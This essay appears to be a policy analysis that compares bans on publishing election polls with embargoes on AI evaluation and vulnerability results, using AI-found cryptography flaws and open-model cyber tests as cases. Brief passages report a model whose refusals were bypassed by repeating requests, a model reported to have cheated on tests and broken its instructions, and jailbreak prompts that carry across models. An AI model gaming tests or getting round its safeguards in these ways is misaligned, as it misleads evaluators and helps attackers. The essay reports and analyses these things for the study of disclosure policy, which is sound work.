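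Their earlier working paper, *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* (2022), estimated the drop at 3 to 4 points but acknowledged similar trends in previous elections. The published figure suggests that much of the original drop would have happened anyway. But most French elections have leaks. The 2017 leak was unusual in its timing and in how confident the outlets were, so a comparison with other years may miss part of the effect that leaks have every time.

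Far fewer people were exposed to the news in the study that found an effect of 1 point than in the one that found 11. Suppose that a fifth of registered voters were still planning to vote when the leak came (a guess), and that 39% of them saw it, the share who had told Harris Interactive that they would look. Then about 8% of registered voters were exposed, and a drop of 1.1 points would mean that about one in seven of them stayed home. In the western territories, the corresponding figure is about one in five. The two studies may therefore have measured much the same reaction, and their results may differ mostly because of how many people got the news in time.

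Studies disagree about which candidates benefit from polls. Grillo and Raiber found no bandwagon effect, but they found suggestive evidence of a small underdog effect, in which the candidate who is behind gains support. This effect may have cut Macron's winning margin, which was about 32 points, by up to 1 point.

### Polls before the vote

A poll that shows a close race can raise turnout. *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2023) examines 52 Swiss referendums. About 90% of voters in the canton of Geneva vote by mail, and the canton records how many ballots arrive each day. The last national poll usually comes out 11 days before the vote, when people are already sending in their ballots, so the daily counts show how voting changes right after the poll.

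When the poll was one standard deviation closer than average, turnout was 0.4 points higher on each of the next three days. It was still higher on the final day, so people weren't just voting earlier. Turnout did not differ before the poll came out. Close polls also led to more political advertising, but only from the third day, too late to explain the higher turnout on the first two days.

The history of Swiss polling supports this. Widely reported national polls began only in 1998. Until then, people had to judge how close a vote was from the opinions around them, which was reliable only if their town voted like the rest of the country. Bursztyn and colleagues found that before 1998, turnout was higher in close votes in these typical towns but not in unusual ones. Once there were polls, the pattern was nearly the same in both.

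This fits well with the French studies. People are more likely to vote if they think their vote could matter, and they are more likely to think so after seeing a close poll than after seeing an exit poll from an election that is already decided.

Bursztyn and colleagues cite two field experiments, by Enos and Fowler and by Gerber and others, that found no change in turnout after randomly chosen voters were told how close an election was. Random assignment usually makes an experiment more convincing than a study of past elections. But the voters who weren't told could read the news, so both groups may have had the same beliefs about how close the election was. That explanation is plausible, although Bursztyn and colleagues have a reason to prefer it.

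Findings differ more on which side gains. In Switzerland, the trailing side gained. Close polls raised turnout more in towns that leaned toward that side, and it then did better there. Brookings describes a field experiment that Kate Orkin ran among voters in a low-income part of Johannesburg, using two polls from before a municipal election. Bursztyn and colleagues cite the study as evidence of a bandwagon effect. They also cite conflicting American research. One study argues that forecasts of an easy victory in 2016 made Hillary Clinton's supporters less likely to vote, while another finds that people are more likely to vote when their side is ahead.

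Laboratory studies avoid some of these problems because the researcher controls who sees the poll. In *The Power of Polls?*, Roy, Singh and Fournier (2021) ran ten experiments in six countries, including Argentina, Canada and the United Kingdom. People took part in simulated campaigns, and only some of them, chosen at random, could see polls. The researchers measured how much information people looked for and how they voted, and whether any effect of the polls depended on partisanship, political knowledge or the way the poll was presented. They still called the effect of polls on voting uncertain after decades of research. Simulations like these are better suited to studying whom people choose than whether they vote, because participants don't have to travel to a polling place or wait in line.

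Candidates also react to information about who is ahead. *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects* (Granzier, Pons and Tricaud, 2023) examines how candidates' past rankings affect the behavior of voters and candidates. Those rankings come from real votes, which are much stronger evidence than a poll, so a poll probably has a smaller effect. In an article for Erasmus University Rotterdam, the economist Dana Sisak describes a theoretical model in which a candidate who learns that she is ahead usually has more reason to spend on her campaign, and her opponent has less. A ban on publishing polls wouldn't prevent this, since candidates would still have private polls.

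### Studies of the bans themselves

All of this evidence is about how information affects voters. To justify a ban, a government would also want to know what effects bans have, and there is little evidence on that.

The most direct test comes from India, where some states vote in phases over several weeks. Exit polls from one phase used to appear before the next, but since February 2010 a law has prohibited publishing them until the last phase is over. *Voting for the Underdog or Jumping on the Bandwagon?* (Chatterjee and Kamal, 2019) compared these states with states that vote on a single day, where exit polls come out too late to affect the vote. After the ban, relative to the single-day states, winners' vote shares rose by about 3 percentage points in state elections and 3.5 in national ones, while the shares of candidates in third place or lower fell by about 3 and 5 points, respectively.

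If the ban was responsible for the front-runners' gains, exit polls had been reducing their vote share. Chatterjee and Kamal call this underdog voting, but the gains came from minor candidates, and the runner-up's share barely changed. Voters who knew who was likely to win may instead have felt freer to cast a protest vote.

It is far from clear that the ban was responsible. In the comparison of state elections, Bihar was the only state that voted in phases, so anything else that changed there, such as the popularity of the state government, would look like an effect of the ban. Before adjusting for factors such as literacy and population, the estimate for winners in those elections is only 0.7 points and not statistically significant. The turnout results also conflict, with a rise of almost 5 points in state elections and no clear change in national ones.

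The national comparison has a different problem. It uses five elections from 1998 to 2014 and treats only the last as covered by the ban. But Chatterjee and Kamal themselves describe an official order against exit polls during the 1998 election, and a study by the economist Manasa Patnam describes a ban as already operating in 2009. If both orders were obeyed, two of the four "before" elections also had little or no exit polling. The article's published version, *Voting for the underdog or jumping on the bandwagon?* (2020), reaches the same main conclusion and also calls the evidence suggestive.

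In *Learning from Exit Polls in Sequential Elections*, Patnam studied India's 2004 election, when the media could publish exit polls freely. She compared people on either side of the boundaries between areas that voted in different phases, who should have been similar except that only some had seen exit polls. Late voters were 20% more likely to vote for parties that the exit polls showed making substantial gains. This need not contradict the study of the ban, because a party can gain a lot and still be far behind. Patnam argues that voters respond to surprises rather than to who is leading, because they take a party's unexpected success as a sign that other people know something good about it.

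A ban may also make it harder for voters to coordinate. Suppose that 40% of voters support a conservative and the rest are split between two similar liberals. If a late poll shows one liberal at 35% and the other at 25%, the weaker one's supporters can see that their votes would be more useful to the stronger one. Without the poll, many of them may stick with a candidate who can't win. In *Regulation Disinformation* (2015), Lago of Universitat Pompeu Fabra, Guinjoan and Bermúdez found that poll embargoes make people less likely to cast an effective strategic vote and more likely to waste their vote, according to a summary by Feltham, Schram and Sloof in *The Role of Opinion Polls in Coordination Amongst Protest Voters* (2025).

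Feltham and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment on a harder version of the problem. Their protest voters wanted the main party to win, but narrowly enough that it would change its policies. If too few protested, the party would ignore them, and if too many did, the other side would win. Polls made a successful protest more likely, both by telling voters how much support each side had and by letting them adjust to one another. Polls also increased protest voting overall, so an embargo would presumably reduce it, which is good or bad depending on one's view of protest votes.

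That is not much evidence for a kind of law that nearly half the world's countries have. Chatterjee and Kamal reviewed the literature in 2019 and named only one similar study, by Morton and colleagues. The French reform in that study was not a ban, since it changed when people voted but not the rules on publication. None of these studies tests the claim that a few days without new polls help voters think about the issues.

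### When an effect is a harm

Morton and colleagues think their results strongly support calls to restrict exit poll information, but this conclusion needs a further argument. The people who stayed home in Guadeloupe could not have changed who became president, and a French presidential election has nothing else on the ballot, so not voting saved them a trip. One can still argue that low turnout weakens the president's mandate, or that it is unfair to ask people to vote after the outcome is decided.

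The harm is easier to see in the United States, where people choose a president and many other officials on the same ballot. In 1980, NBC declared Ronald Reagan the winner at 8:15 pm Eastern time, while people in the West were still voting. A Californian who heard the news and went home without voting also missed voting in a local race that might have been close. Morton and colleagues review the research on whether such early calls reduce turnout and call it inconclusive, partly because some of it used unreliable surveys.

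Almost anyone would think it bad for polling error to decide a vote. Bursztyn and colleagues simulated how Swiss referendums would have turned out if the polls had shown a closer or less close race, as they easily might have with a different sample or method. Several results, on subjects such as immigration, pensions and corporate taxes, could have changed. Although these are simulations, they give legislators a reason to worry about a single influential poll. They are a weaker reason to ban polls, because having several independent polls would also reduce the effect of any one error.

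In other cases, people disagree about whether the same effect is good or bad. Justice Kapunan worried that surveys make a vote for a trailing candidate look wasted, whereas Lago and colleagues think voters who lack that information are the ones who waste their votes. Morton and colleagues mention a study of California's 2008 presidential primary in which people who had to vote by mail gave more votes to candidates who had already dropped out, and it is hard to see how those voters benefited from knowing less.

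### What a legislator could claim

Among restrictions on polls, the evidence best supports withholding exit polls and early results from people who can still vote. Seeing this information probably lowers turnout, and only some voters see it, which was the inequality that persuaded Canada's Supreme Court in *Bryan*. But both French studies support changing the voting schedule at least as much as restricting publication. The western territories now vote without knowing the result, and this change didn't require publishers to withhold anything.

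The case for a ban of a week or more before the vote is much weaker. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary polls help the leader or the underdog, so a legislator can't promise that a blackout will remove a known bias. The *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe* accepts that polls may significantly affect the vote but still advises against excessively long bans. A legislator who wants higher turnout should be especially careful about citing the French results to support a long blackout, because if the Swiss findings hold elsewhere, hiding the polls before a close election would keep some people from voting.

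## Can publication be timed so that defenders act first?

Developers can time publication so that defenders act first, provided that somebody fixes the problem before an attacker discovers it. Security researchers have done this with software bugs for decades. The same approach suits the individual flaws that an AI model finds, because somebody usually maintains the affected product. It works much less well for the model's ability to find flaws, which nobody can patch.

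### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a bug that lets an attacker take over a phone by sending it a photo. She reports it privately to the manufacturer, with enough detail to reproduce the attack, and says when she will publish. The manufacturer confirms the bug, writes a patch, tests it and sends it to users. She then publishes the details so other programmers can avoid the same mistake and outsiders can check that the patch works.

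A researcher who reports a software flaw sets a deadline because a manufacturer that knows nobody will publish has little reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the manufacturer fixes the flaw in time, the team gives users another 30 days to install the patch (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). The team's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, lists a macOS flaw that the team reported to Apple on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. If Apple ships a fix on December 15, the details can stay private until about January 14. If Apple ships no fix by the deadline, Project Zero can publish on January 28, although a manufacturer that is nearly finished can ask for 14 more days.

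The extra 30 days exist because attackers also read the published details. Hackers began scanning for vulnerable copies of F5 Networks' BIG-IP software soon after technical details of its flaws came out, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and manufacturers, is stricter. It normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not there is a patch. It may move the date if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the fix requires changing an established technical standard. Project Zero shortens its own deadline to seven days when attackers are already using a flaw. At that point at least one attacker knows about the flaw, and most of the people who don't know about it are potential victims.

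Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published a short notice within about a week of each report. The notice names the manufacturer, the product and the deadline, but Project Zero releases no technical details or attack code before the deadline expires (iTnews, *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*). In the announcement, the team's Tim Willis said the reason was the "upstream gap" (Willis 2025). When a chip company fixes its driver, the phone makers that use the driver still have to pass the fix on, and the phone's owner is only safe after installing it. With an early notice, phone makers know to expect something. Attackers learn very little from a notice that names macOS, for example, since everyone already assumes it has undiscovered flaws.

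### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

Disclosure deadlines probably lead software manufacturers to patch flaws sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated that, on any given day, a manufacturer that hadn't yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so after the flaw became public as before. This is good evidence that publicity speeds up patching. It is less direct evidence about deadlines, which work by threatening publicity, and the data are from the early 2000s.

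According to Project Zero's own, more recent figures, manufacturers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier, and had fixed about 93% of the 376 flaws it reported from 2019 to 2021. But these figures have no comparison group. Manufacturers may have been getting faster anyway, and they presumably take a report from Google more seriously than one from a student.

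Neither source is enough to determine whether a 45-day deadline is better than a 90-day one. A shorter deadline gets some patches out sooner but puts people at risk if their manufacturer misses it.

### Two proposals for AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for flaws in AI models. Outside researchers would file standardized reports, developers would run disclosure programs that protect those researchers from legal threats, and a coordination center would pass each report to every company it affects. Sharing reports with every affected company matters because AI flaws often carry over from one model to another. A prompt that gets around the safeguards of one company's model may well work on other companies' models, so telling only the first company could leave the others exposed.

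This is close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, because each developer can change its own safeguards. Coordination is harder when the report is about what a model can do. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a developer or evaluator that finds evidence of a dangerous capability report it to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would sort the reports and pass the important ones to whoever can respond, such as a health agency for a biological capability.

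The proposal is more an early-warning system for defenders than a plan for publication. It would give the government as much time as possible, but an agency that receives a warning may have its own reasons to keep it secret. The American testing unit CAISI, an obvious candidate to serve as the clearinghouse, has stopped publishing its own results. To inform the public as well, the system would need its own deadline for publication.

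### HAWK: a secret with nobody to protect

In 2026, AI models found weaknesses in cryptography on three publicly known occasions, each handled differently. Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. If a model finds an easier way to solve one, the flaw is in the mathematics, so correcting a few lines of code won't fix it.

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message. Its designers built it to resist quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes in use today. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a future standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

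The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. For the HAWK-512 version, it cut the estimated work of recovering a key from 2^150 operations to 2^108, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor's newsletter that cites NIST's public forum. That is about four trillion times less work, though still far more than anyone can do. The attack did recover a key in a few hours for HAWK-256, a weak version that the designers published as a practice target.

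Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and agreed with them to make it public on July 28. That day it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) and the full paper, with code that runs the attack. A cryptographer confirmed the result on the forum within about five hours. The designers withdrew HAWK roughly 17 hours after the announcement, because restoring its security would have meant doubling its key size, and small size was its main selling point.

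The speed is a little misleading, since the designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics. The delay didn't protect any users, because HAWK had none. The best argument for it is that Anthropic might have been wrong, and a false report could waste a lot of other people's time. In a companion project, Mythos took about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

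The secret also came close to getting out. A researcher on the forum used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find a weaker attack on HAWK by a different route, and disclosed it in a draft dated July 17. Later in the week of the announcement, a human cryptographer reached results similar to Claude's, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). One of the Leiden researchers who had been working on an attack thought only a modest step had been missing.

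In July, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that would immediately affect systems in use, and said that academics, governments and industry would all have to help answer the question. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration and the leading AI companies had been discussing encryption privately since the summer.

 

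### The lattice papers: full publication with a second opinion

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main standards for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Anthropic published the method in full, with computer-checked proofs.

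The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed the findings and concluded that the attack doesn't break either standard. It expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to keep moving to post-quantum systems. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, agrees that the attack would need quantum resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten anything in use. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

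Full publication seems right here. No attacker has the machine needed to carry out the attack, and the people choosing encryption for the next 20 years need to know that the margin of safety has shrunk. The panel also gave readers an opinion from outside the company whose model found the attack.

Even so, many people misunderstood the papers, largely because of a different, unpublished result. The NSA issued a warning two days later, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked it to the lattice papers. That was a natural guess, but Anthropic and OpenAI said on December 5 that the warning and the papers were unrelated. For three days, a reader could easily have concluded that the new standards were in trouble, even though the government was urging everyone to adopt them.

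### The December warning: a headline without a method

The weaknesses behind the warning of December 2 are in cryptography that people already use. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found them separately while testing unreleased models, according to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they haven't named the affected algorithms.

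The official messages were hard to reconcile. The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, and said the discoveries, combined with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency also called for urgency, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

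These statements can all be true. The NSA worries about adversaries who record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, so a diplomat's cables may be at risk today even if nobody can yet read them. A shop taking card payments has less reason to worry about this. But the announcements didn't explain the difference, and other people offered their own interpretations. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older methods, was affected. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the wording that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, that RSA might do as a temporary substitute, and that the attack runs on ordinary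 computers. VandeHei reports that the companies hadn't cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technical officer, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

Bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, fell almost 14% on December 3 before recovering some of the loss (The Korea Times, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*, 2026). An analyst at the investment firm CoinShares attributed the selling "in significant part" to fears about cryptography (Inquisitr, *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning*, 2026). By December 5 the price was below $41,000, about half its level on November 4 (Inquisitr, *Bitcoin falls below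 $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022*, 2026).

The warning can't explain that whole decline. The reported percentages imply that the price was about $82,000 on November 4 and about $59,000 just before the December 3 fall, so more than half of the month's loss had already happened. The reaction was also at least partly reasonable, since weaker cryptography makes bitcoin worth less. Some owners could also protect their coins. Within hours of the warning, four wallets that had been inactive since Bitcoin's first year moved 50 bitcoins each to more secure kinds of address.

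Here is how the three cases compare.

| | HAWK | Lattice papers | December weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the affected system in use? | No | Yes, but the attack needs a quantum computer nobody has | Yes |
| What the public got | The full method and working code | The full method and an expert panel's assessment | The existence of the weaknesses and advice to switch |
| Who has to act | The designers | Standards bodies, with no emergency | Everyone who uses the old methods |
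| End of the secrecy | July 28, by agreement | November 30 | No date announced |

The December case is staged disclosure, not an embargo, because the method has no release date.

### Delaying the paper or delaying the research

Anthropic and OpenAI say they look for such weaknesses to learn what a model can do before they release it, and because finding a weakness early gives defenders time. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

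Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure when defenders need time, but objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have publicly tried to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

The joint statement quotes this argument with approval, but research at both companies appears to have stopped. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a republished Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements.

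The argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a discovery that hasn't been made. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role, saying that "who sees what when" was its decision.

But the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of the sources, who noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up most of the lead. The security expert Christopher Soghoian argued that foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't. Another problem with a first-look rule is that the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has a reason to keep a useful weakness secret. It doesn't seem to have done that in December,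 when it warned the public sooner than even the companies expected.

Goldwasser's distinction seems sound, because a delay helps only if someone fixes the problem in the meantime, and stopping the research leaves fewer people who can identify what needs fixing.

### The cost of waiting

The longer a result is kept secret, the more likely it is that somebody else will find it. If the chance of that is 1% a day, the chance that nobody else has found it after 90 days is 0.99^90, or about 40%. The table gives this probability for other rates and periods.

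| Daily chance of rediscovery | 7 days | 45 days | 90 days | 180 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99% | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| 1% | 93% | 64% | 40% | 16% |
| 3% | 81% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

Nobody knows the true rate of rediscovery for AI findings. In the HAWK case, the private period lasted between four and eight weeks, and one other team had an attack by the end of it. Taken at face value, that is a rate of roughly 2% to 4% a day, but it comes from a single case, and the other attack was weaker. NIST had invited the whole field to attack HAWK, so a bug in an obscure product would probably stay hidden longer.

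Waiting can be worthwhile even if the flaw has only a 40% chance of going unrediscovered for 90 days, which implies a daily chance of rediscovery of about 1%. Suppose that one in five of the people who might rediscover it is an attacker, and the rest would report it. The daily chance that an attacker finds it is then 0.2%, which adds up to about 16% over 90 days. That is much better than publishing the method at once, which would give it to every attacker on the first day with no patch available, as long as the patch arrives.

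If no patch is coming, waiting is worse by the same calculation. Attackers get the method on day 90 instead of day 1, and defenders face a 16% risk for three months without being told about it.

The rate also won't stay constant, because it rises as other models improve and can jump when people learn from a headline where to look. If a public warning raises it from 1% to 3% a day, the chance that the method stays secret for 90 days drops from 40% to 6%. Project Zero's notices avoid this because they reveal so little. The December warning revealed more, particularly once readers had narrowed it down to elliptic curves.

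### A timetable for an invented case

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on remote-access gateways, the devices that let hospital staff log in from home. Without human help, the model breaks into gateways from three manufacturers, using five flaws that nobody had reported. The developer could release the result like this.

| Day | Who learns | What they learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A small team at the developer | Everything |
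| 1 | Each manufacturer | The raw material for its own product, meaning the flaws and the working attack |
| 1 | CERT/CC and a government AI institute | The headline, the scores, the method and the affected products |
| 7 | The public | The headline finding, and the date by which the flaws will be public |
| 14 | Security teams at hospitals and utilities | How to detect the attack, and which settings block it |
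| 30 | The public | The scores, the limits of the test and an outline of the method |
| 30 days after each patch | The public | The details of that flaw |
| 90 | The public | The details of any flaw still without a patch |

The public learns on day 7 that a model can do this, because hospitals can start preparing without knowing which flaws it used. The notice leaves out the manufacturers' names because a gateway is a small target, and naming it would save an attacker a lot of searching. Disclosing "a flaw in macOS" would narrow the search much less, since macOS includes so much software.

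Suppose that on day 40 a security firm catches criminals using one of the five flaws. At a 1% daily chance of rediscovery, the chance that somebody would find it by then was about one in three. The seven-day rule applies to that flaw, so its details come out by day 47, whether or not the flaw is patched, and the manufacturer warns its customers immediately. The other four flaws stay on the original schedule. A leak or an independent publication would have the same effect. Launching the model would not, since that doesn't make the gateways any safer.

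CERT/CC, rather than the developer, should decide whether one of these events has happened, because a developer with an upcoming launch might want to delay bad news.

The table leaves out the exact set-up that got the model to perform so well, because that set-up will still work on other products after all three manufacturers patch their gateways.

### When there is no owner and no patch

Coordinated disclosure assumes that there is somebody to tell who can fix the problem. A software manufacturer can fix a flaw in its product, and HAWK's designers could withdraw it. But no single party controls a new hacking ability. A developer can restrict its own model or train it to refuse, but it can't do anything about another company's model or an open one that people have already downloaded.

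Deadlines are also much less effective here. A deadline pushes a manufacturer to fix a flaw before publication embarrasses it, but if a model can help a novice with virology, no manufacturer is responsible for fixing people's vulnerability to viruses. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders more carefully, and governments can stockpile drugs, but these measures take far longer than 90 days and are never fully complete.

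It is also unclear who should be told first when nearly everyone is a defender. In December, eight large technology companies publicly backed the government's call on the day of the warning, and Cloudflare's chief executive had already received a briefing. A regional hospital, which also had old encryption to replace and fewer staff to do it, found out from the news.

Bitcoin is an extreme example because nobody is in charge of it, so there was no manufacturer to warn privately. Getting users to move their coins required telling all of them, and therefore telling attackers too. The bank Standard Chartered halved its 2027 price forecast for Bitcoin, partly because Bitcoin's decentralized governance could slow the upgrade.

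When a fix depends on millions of people, the headline finding has to be published early, because telling people is part of the fix. The method can stay private for longer, but probably not long enough for defenders to finish. According to Otto, the American government's deadline for completing its move to post-quantum cryptography is 2030. Even if the daily chance of rediscovery is only 0.1%, a method that is still secret on December 2, 2026 has less than a one-in-four chance of staying secret until the end of 2030. It has about an 81% chance of staying secret until the middle of 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have moved their systems.

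## Which lessons from poll blackouts apply to AI evaluations?

The objections to poll blackouts apply most strongly to withholding an AI evaluation's headline finding. A rule against publishing what a model can do would favor insiders and treat ordinary readers as unable to handle the news, much as a poll blackout does. The objections are much weaker for a working attack, which someone could use to break into a hospital, a risk that publishing an opinion poll doesn't carry.

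A leaky poll blackout still keeps polls from most voters, but a leaky embargo on a hacking method probably won't keep it from the few people who would misuse it. The court rulings on polls bear directly only on governments that forbid other people to publish, and most unpublished AI results are secret today for other reasons.

### Many voters, few attackers

Any harm a poll does comes from slightly changing the behavior of many people, so a ban can be useful even when it leaks. Most French adults told Harris Interactive that they wouldn't look for early figures, and Canada's Supreme Court could reasonably hold in *Bryan* that private emails about early results didn't matter much as long as the law stopped wide distribution.

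Unlike a poll blackout, an embargo on dangerous details has to hold almost completely to be worth much. A leaked poll that reached one voter in a thousand would hardly ever change an election. A hacking method leaked to an obscure forum might reach just as small a share of the public, but the people on that forum are there because they want such methods, and one competent group may be enough to shut down a hospital.

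The number of people affected matters in court too. The majority in *Thomson*, the case about Canada's three-day ban, wanted evidence that misleading polls affected many voters. A government that wants to suppress a working attack shouldn't have to show that many readers would use it, but it should have to show that some attackers would learn something they couldn't easily guess. This is hard to show for most headlines.

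The two kinds of secrecy also reflect distrust of different people. Justice Bastarache found it insulting to shield voters from information because it might influence them. Keeping a browser exploit from criminals doesn't insult the public, who have no use for it. But it would be insulting for a developer or an official to withhold a headline result for fear that people will panic or sell their shares, because they would be judging how ordinary readers will handle accurate information. The Philippine court said the bandwagon effect was the voters' own business, and that answer seems just as good here.

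### No election day

A poll blackout ends naturally when voting does, because there is no longer a vote to protect. An embargo on a single software flaw can similarly end once the flaw is patched, but a model's general ability to find flaws has no such endpoint. Whoever embargoes results about that ability therefore has to choose an end date, or the results will be withheld indefinitely.

On the other hand, delay usually does less harm in AI. A poll is worthless after the election, but a capability result published six months late can still help someone design the next test or check whether the developer's assurances were true. Justice Mendoza's argument that a temporary ban is still a total ban therefore applies less strongly to a late system card than to a poll blackout.

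Most decisions that rely on an evaluation result have no fixed date, though some do, such as a vote in a legislature. For security teams, the result loses value gradually as other models catch up with the one in the report.

### Lighter means

In the poll cases, judges repeatedly asked why a government had banned a poll instead of requiring the pollster to print the sample size and method. A government that banned AI evaluation results would find that question even harder to answer, because there are more options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A developer can release the headline and scores but withhold the raw material, as OpenAI did with much of its testing of Astra.

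Publishing more about a misleading poll, including its method, corrects it without hurting anyone, but publishing an AI evaluation's method is sometimes dangerous. Outsiders need that method to correct a misleading headline about a model, and the same fact that would reassure a hospital might also help someone attack it. The courts that ruled on poll blackouts never had to deal with this conflict. Showing the method to an independent body only partly resolves it.

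Justice Kapunan's best argument for the Philippine blackout was that nobody has time to check a survey published the day before a vote. That argument doesn't apply well to AI evaluations, because a rival laboratory that doubts a published score can usually say so a week later, and readers can still use the correction.

### Private access

Pollsters complain that a blackout leaves the latest figures to parties and investors who can pay for them. The complaint is stronger for AI. Anyone with enough money can commission a private poll, but outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, so the developer decides who learns the results.

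Some of those insiders do useful work, though. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. A campaign strategist with a private poll doesn't fix anything for anyone else. (What the defenders got early was the model itself, though. The public already knew what it could do.)

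### Anyone can test a released model

French election figures leaked because someone who had them passed them on. AI evaluation results can also become public without a leak, because outsiders can reproduce them. A Belgian broadcaster couldn't have rerun a French polling firm's count, but a university or a foreign government can test a model once it is on sale and publish the results.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to let anyone download it by July 27. On July 23, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed an average of 17 steps of AISI's 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished all 32 in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks about browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious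 outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the best models did so on about 20. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks.

Private firms did the same. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports no verified solutions on the firm's harder set of challenges. Irregular later tested GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that the model completed multistage attacks and violated its instructions (Pogorelec 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

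Such tests can be cheap to run. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the 32-step attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Building a good test network costs far more, but several organizations already have one.

The reported halt to publications by CAISI, the American testing unit, evidently doesn't cover Chinese models. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, joined in publishing the Kimi K3 results two weeks later and published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, all after officials had reportedly told it to stop. Its written comparison with Kimi K3 averages the scores of "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. So the US government is publishing results about companies that can't stop it, much as Belgian broadcasters did with French elections. If Washington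 banned publication of results about American models, foreign institutes could still publish them.

Outsiders do learn less about closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. If a model refuses to attempt an attack, a tester with an ordinary account can't always tell whether it could have carried it out. The British and American institutes tested American models with the safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's help. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also make organizations register before using the versions that are best at exploiting flaws. An embargo on a closed model's test results could still keep the best estimate of its abilities private while worse ones circulated.

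### How long before open models catch up

Those obstacles mostly disappear with open-weight models. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. So an embargo on a closed model's results is nearly pointless once an open-weight model can do the same things.

There are several estimates of how long that takes. AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured hacking ability. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's analysis, also measures general ability, as does Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

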